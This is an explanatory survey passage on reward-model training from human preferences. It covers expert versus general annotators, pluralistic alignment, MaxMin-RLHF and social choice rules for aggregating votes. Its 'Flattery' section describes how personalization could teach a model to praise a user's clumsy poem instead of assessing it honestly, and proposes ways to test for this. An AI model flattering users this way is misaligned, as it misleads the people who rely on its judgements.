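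Small amounts of expert data can improve a reward model. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took paragraphs that professional writers had edited after language models wrote them, and treated each edited version as the better one. They trained a reward model on 1,000 such examples, and it reached 74% accuracy on a collection of mostly expert judgements of writing, where leading language models did little better than chance. Nine experienced writers later agreed with the reward model's choices 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores differed by more than one point.

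Many of the test pairs contained one human text and one AI text, so the reward model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognizing AI text. The 66% agreement is more useful because the writers in that test compared AI-generated paragraphs with one another.

### Choosing, checking and paying experts

These projects chose their experts by credentials, tests or both. Credentials are easy to verify but can be too broad, as the immunology questions suggest. A test measures the skill more directly, but someone has to decide which answers pass. For WritingPreferenceBench, candidates had to critique sample texts in line with the project's own scoring guide. Those who passed received eight hours of training, which included scoring 50 examples and discussing their disagreements. Such training makes labels more consistent, but later agreement partly reflects the training, so it is no longer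 independent evidence that the experts are right.

The best checks assess each annotator without comparing their answers to other people's. Dorm and Vesterbacka repeated eight answers for each expert to measure self-consistency, and let experts mark claims they could not assess. Hirota and colleagues gave experts only patents they could confidently interpret. In the study of literary excerpts, readers had to justify each choice with evidence from the text. The researchers excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons, and flagged those whose reasons contradicted their choices.

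Expert time is expensive. The trained readers earned $75 for judging ten pairs, or $7.50 a pair, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Three trained readers cost $22.50 per pair. Nineteen general readers, who together are about as reliable, would cost less only if each spent under about five minutes on a pair. At $7.50 each, one judgement per pair would cost $300,000 for a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 40,000 pairs. The seven students who judged psychological depth earned $100 each for 60 pairs, or about $1.67 a pair, so the price depends heavily on who counts as qualified.

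### Most users are not experts

Training a chatbot on the preferences of 28 literary writers may lead it to write stories that most users like less. The general readers preferred the AI excerpts, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* argues that these readers better represent the people who buy books. It also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

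This objection is weak when users want something they cannot check. Someone who asks about a drug wants a correct answer, and would presumably trust a pharmacist over a vote of other patients. The objection is much stronger for a bedtime story. If the reader enjoys the story, an expert's complaint about the imagery is not obviously a reason to change it.

Experts may still be useful for predicting what users will come to dislike. People notice clichés only after seeing them many times, and trained readers, who have read a great deal, penalized them. A user may like their first story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias but react more like a critic by the fiftieth. Researchers could test this by having general readers judge AI stories every day for several weeks and checking whether their choices move towards those of trained readers.

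Developers could also ask experts to mark factual errors, clichés and failures to match a requested style, and ask ordinary users which response they prefer. This would keep an expert's dislike of long explanations from overruling a user who wanted one. It would not settle which story to write for the general readers in the excerpt study, because they were divided and chose the human excerpts 43% of the time.

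## Keeping differences in preference

The general readers of literary excerpts chose the AI version 57% of the time, so training a model on the more popular style would disappoint a large minority. Supporters of preference pluralism want training to represent both sides of such a split. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and so treats informative variation between people as noise. They add that one general-purpose model now serves people with very different aims, who will want to adjust it. They also regard accepting competing values as good in itself.

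### Three kinds of pluralistic model

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. If a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the model would give reasons for choosing each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

A steerable model adapts to a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or one user's tastes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steering.

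A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 60% of that population prefers gold, the model recommends gold in 60% of conversations.

A model that always gives every reasonable answer cannot also give single answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend different kinds of model for different uses, and acknowledge that random variation would be unwelcome in customer support. Several answers may help someone who wants advice, while proportional answers suit researchers who simulate a survey.

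Their evidence that ordinary training reduces pluralism is about the distributional kind. They compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after it. Every model they tested on that survey moved further from people's answers. But Japanese and US answers were only 0.26 apart, so even before alignment training, Gemma's answers were further from US answers than Japanese people's were. Undoing the effect of alignment training would not be enough to make a model represent a population.

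These models are old, and survey answers are much simpler than stories. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure such mismatches but few try to correct them.

### Ten votes and their shares

The available methods differ in how much of the disagreement they keep. Suppose ten annotators split six to four on the goldfish poems, and the developer knows that six are teachers and four are poets:

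| | Couplets much better | Couplets slightly better | Looser poem slightly better | Looser poem much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A majority label records only that the couplets won. The simplest alternative is to train on the vote shares, which changes the loss for this pair to

loss = −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers the couplets. The loss is lowest when p is 0.6, which requires a score gap of 0.41. With a majority label, the loss would keep falling as p approached 1. Training on each of the ten votes separately has the same effect as using the shares.

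This method needs only a few votes per pair, but it doesn't record who voted or how strongly they felt. The last stage of training can also undo its effect, because at common values of β that stage would still amplify the couplets' lead until the model almost never produced the looser poem.

### Reward models with a mean and a variance

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response, a mean score μ and a variance σ². The variance represents how much annotators differ about the response. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve with

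mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers based ρ on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted share of each answer close to its actual share of the votes.

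For the ten votes, the best-fitting curve has a mean of about 0.25 in favour of the couplets and a standard deviation of about 2.9. If all ten preferences had been slight, the mean would be about 0.2 and the standard deviation only about 1. This method can therefore distinguish a strong split from a mild one, which vote shares cannot do. But a bell curve has a single peak, so it predicts that about 14% of annotators would call this pair a tie, although none did. It also doesn't show that the teachers and poets were mostly on opposite sides.

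Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method identifies strongly contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a reward model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random other pair. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for an ordinary reward model to 0.615, without making preference predictions less accurate. Guessing would score 0.5, so about a quarter of that gain only brought the model up to chance. On HelpSteer2, AUROC rose from 0.482 to 0.582. A reward model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, but was about two points less accurate.

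Even this modest ability can help find prompts that need a policy. Zhang and colleagues used the rating-share model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on AI judges. On 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused. The researchers did not train a language model with these rewards, so the effect on its writing is unknown.

### Models of groups and individuals

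A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group. Five of the six teachers chose the couplets, so the teachers' model would score the couplets 1.61 higher. Three of the four poets chose the looser poem, so the poets' model would score that poem 1.10 higher. A language model given the user's profession could then write couplets for teachers and looser verse for poets. Eight of the ten people would get the poem they chose, compared with six if everyone got the couplets. A separate reward model for each person would satisfy all ten, if every vote reflected a real preference.

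*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups people by their choices, without relying on profession or other known characteristics. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that makes that person's choices most probable. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For example, if one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.34. If another gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 0.07, so the annotator joins the first group.

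This method requires many choices from each person. If each person voted only once, the method would put everyone who chose the couplets in one group and everyone else in another. The researcher must also decide how many groups to look for.

Few datasets have enough people and enough answers from each person. Chua and colleagues describe PRISM as covering 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which is an average of only 20 per country. Even if all 20 judged the same pair of responses, an estimate that 60% preferred one would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. PRISM is therefore better suited to studying individuals or large groups than to representing each country. The PERSONA dataset simulates 1,500 users instead, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Simulation is much cheaper, but it can't show whether real people would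 make the same choices.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer who must offer everyone the same model needs a way to choose between groups. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

lowest average score in any group − β × distance from the starting model

At each step, training finds the group that currently gives the model the lowest score and adjusts the model towards that group's preferences.

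To apply this to the ten votes, ignore the penalty and measure each group's satisfaction by the share of its members who get the poem they chose. If the model writes the couplets a fraction x of the time, the shares are

teachers: 1/6 + 2x/3

poets: 3/4 − x/2

Both are 50% when x is one half, so the best model alternates between the poems. This satisfies 50% of the poets, compared with 25% if the model always wrote couplets. But on average five of the ten people get the poem they chose, instead of six.

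Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a model trained with a single reward model falls short of what a group could have had. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They also measured how well a single reward model predicted two simulated groups' choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
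| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

A majority of two to one was enough to reduce accuracy for the minority to about the level of guessing.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews without regard to length, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review could satisfy everyone, whereas no single answer could satisfy both the teachers and the poets.

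A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with conflicting preferences. On one dataset, the MaxMin model beat its starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. Ordinary RLHF scored 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times as large. The comparison with equal groups is probably fairer, since the MaxMin reward models also appear to have learned from equal groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so the eight-point gap for the second group in that comparison could easily be due to chance. Real annotators would also be less consistent than simulated ones.

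### How feedback from different people changed models

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on feedback from real groups, using equal amounts from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic responses than those trained on men's (0.035 lower on a scale from 0 to 1). Emotional awareness scores were about five points out of 100 higher for models trained on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants.

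These results show that the choice of annotators affects a model's behaviour, but they don't show that one group's feedback is better. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so they might also have rated the models trained on their feedback more highly than GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two experts, but did not ask each group to judge the model trained on its own ratings.

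The way of combining ratings mattered more than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which hides disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating, and this complicates their conclusion. Averaging and majority voting both give one label per response, so the number of labels does not explain why averaging did better than majority voting. It may have done better because it keeps some of the strength of people's views.

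Majority voting was also a weak baseline. About three people chose among five options for each response, so they must often have given three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

### Whose preferences count, and how

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Chua and colleagues cite Conitzer and colleagues (2024) for the view that combining preferences is a moral choice about the design of a system and not a neutral step. The ten votes show why. If a strong preference counts as 2 and a slight one as 1, four defensible rules give three different results:

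| What the rule counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Each person's choice | Couplets, by six votes to four |
| Each person's strength of preference | Couplets, by an average of 0.20 |
| Strength of preference, with each group counting equally | Looser poem, by an average of 0.04 |
| Satisfaction in the worst-served group | Each poem half of the time |

How the groups are defined matters as much as the rule. If the developer had divided the same ten people into morning and evening shifts, and each shift had voted three to two for the couplets, protecting the worst-served group would have meant always writing couplets.

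The choice of zero point can also change the result. Bradley-Terry scores have meaning only relative to one another, so someone has to decide how to compare the teachers' scores with the poets'. If the looser poem scores zero for both groups, the couplets score 1.61 for teachers and −1.10 for poets, and the max-min rule favours writing only the looser poem. If each group's less popular poem scores zero, the rule favours writing couplets about 41% of the time.

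Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules in which a developer can adjust the concern for people who do badly:

welfare = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is each person's satisfaction, a positive number, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When α is 1, it gives the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Suppose one poem gives two readers satisfaction of 9 and 1, while another gives both of them 4. The first poem scores higher on the ordinary average, 5 to 4, but the second scores higher on the geometric mean, 4 to 3, and on the lowest satisfaction, 4 to 1.

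No value of α is neutral. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a rule based on majorities can oppress minorities, while one based on total satisfaction can give fanatics too much influence. A developer who uses the majority label has also chosen a rule, perhaps without considering the alternatives.

### Noise and stereotypes

Methods that preserve disagreement may also preserve mistakes. If the poet who chose the couplets had clicked the wrong button, an individual model would keep giving that person the wrong kind of poem. Max-min training could also keep optimizing for a group of careless annotators, because their meaningless answers might give the group the lowest score whatever the model wrote.

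Collecting more answers from each person makes it easier to tell careless answers from real differences in taste, because random mistakes average out and settled tastes do not. Variance alone can't separate the two, because the reward model of Zhang and colleagues would also predict a wide spread for careless answers. The MaxMin experiments used simulated annotators, so they don't resolve this problem.

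Replacing individuals with groups makes single mistakes matter less, but risks stereotyping. One of the six teachers preferred the looser poem, and a model given only that person's profession would predict the wrong preference. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can oversimplify complex perspectives.

The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected suggest that this risk is serious. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the figure refers to odds. If half of the women gave a response a certain toxicity rating or higher, about 45% of the men would too. The largest significant difference was in helpfulness. If half of the people aged 18–30 gave a response a certain helpfulness rating or higher, about 37% of those aged 51–60 would too. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups they compared, so knowing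 someone's group would be little help in predicting that person's rating.

One reply is to group people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, so that a teacher who likes looser verse can join the poets. This avoids inferring people's preferences from their profession or ethnicity, but it still treats everyone in a group as having the same preferences.

### Flattery

Personalization could also teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who shares a clumsy poem may prefer praise to criticism, and a reward model trained on that person's choices would score praise highly. Better data would not solve this, because the reward model would be predicting that person's preference correctly.

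Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers should limit how users can steer a model. A developer could, for example, let a user's preferences affect the model's tone and length but not its assessment of a poem. To test whether the limit worked, the developer could present the same poem once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the assessment changed. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues measured flattery.

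### Questions with one right answer

Some prompts in preference datasets have a single correct answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who was president at the time, and advised the user to check recent sources. An annotator might reasonably prefer a shorter response, but a model should not name Zuma in proportion to how many annotators preferred brevity.

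Sorensen and colleagues accept this and distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers can add further limits for safety.

The definitions allow popularity to substitute for evidence. According to Surge AI, 80% of people give the same wrong answer to the problem about Anne, and the definitions would count that answer as reasonable, perhaps as correct. To avoid this, developers would need to check the evidence first and consult opinion only where the evidence doesn't settle the question.

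Showing several answers also risks false balance, which makes a weak claim look as strong as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving the support for each answer, but note that language models were poor at expressing certainty.

Safety poses a similar problem for rules that protect minorities. If one group wants instructions for hurting people, the max-min rule would protect its preferences like any others. A developer therefore has to exclude unacceptable responses before applying the rule, so someone other than the annotators decides what is unacceptable. Pluralism doesn't always make a model less safe, though. In the study by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most.

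### Checking annotators without agreement

If a developer wants to keep differences in preference, disagreement with others is not a good reason to dismiss an annotator. Ali and colleagues used other checks. They recruited only people with approval ratings above 95% on the recruitment site, and included two questions that told participants which answer to select. They excluded people who finished in less than five minutes, when the median was about ten, and looked for people who gave the same rating on all five qualities. They removed about a quarter of their recruits.

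These checks catch inattention without penalizing unusual taste, but identical ratings for different qualities can be ambiguous. Someone who strongly agrees that a response is both toxic and helpful may be careless, or may see good and bad in the same text. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic.

Repeated questions and written reasons also remain useful, because neither requires annotators to agree with each other. Chua and colleagues collected a short reason for each rating.

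A developer can also hide some of a person's answers and try to predict them from the rest. If the person's remaining answers predict the hidden ones better than other people's answers do, the person probably has their own standard. Hirota and colleagues had an AI judge predict the scores of experts on business ideas, using only examples based on other patents, and the experts mostly passed this test.

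Some of the advantage of using an expert's own scores could come from learning how strict that expert was. But those scores also helped with picking out strong ideas, a coarser measure that should depend less on strictness. For technical validity, the result was 0.71 with the same expert's scores and 0.59 with other experts'. The researchers discarded predictions when the judge reported low confidence, so these results may not hold for the ideas that are hardest to judge.

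Predicting a participant's answers requires more data than most projects collect. Ali and colleagues had only five responses from each participant, too few to hide some and predict them from the rest. Even with 20 hidden answers, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Lazy habits are predictable too, so a developer should check whether a simple rule, such as choosing the longer or first response, predicts the hidden answers just as well. Factual tasks still need hidden items with known answers.
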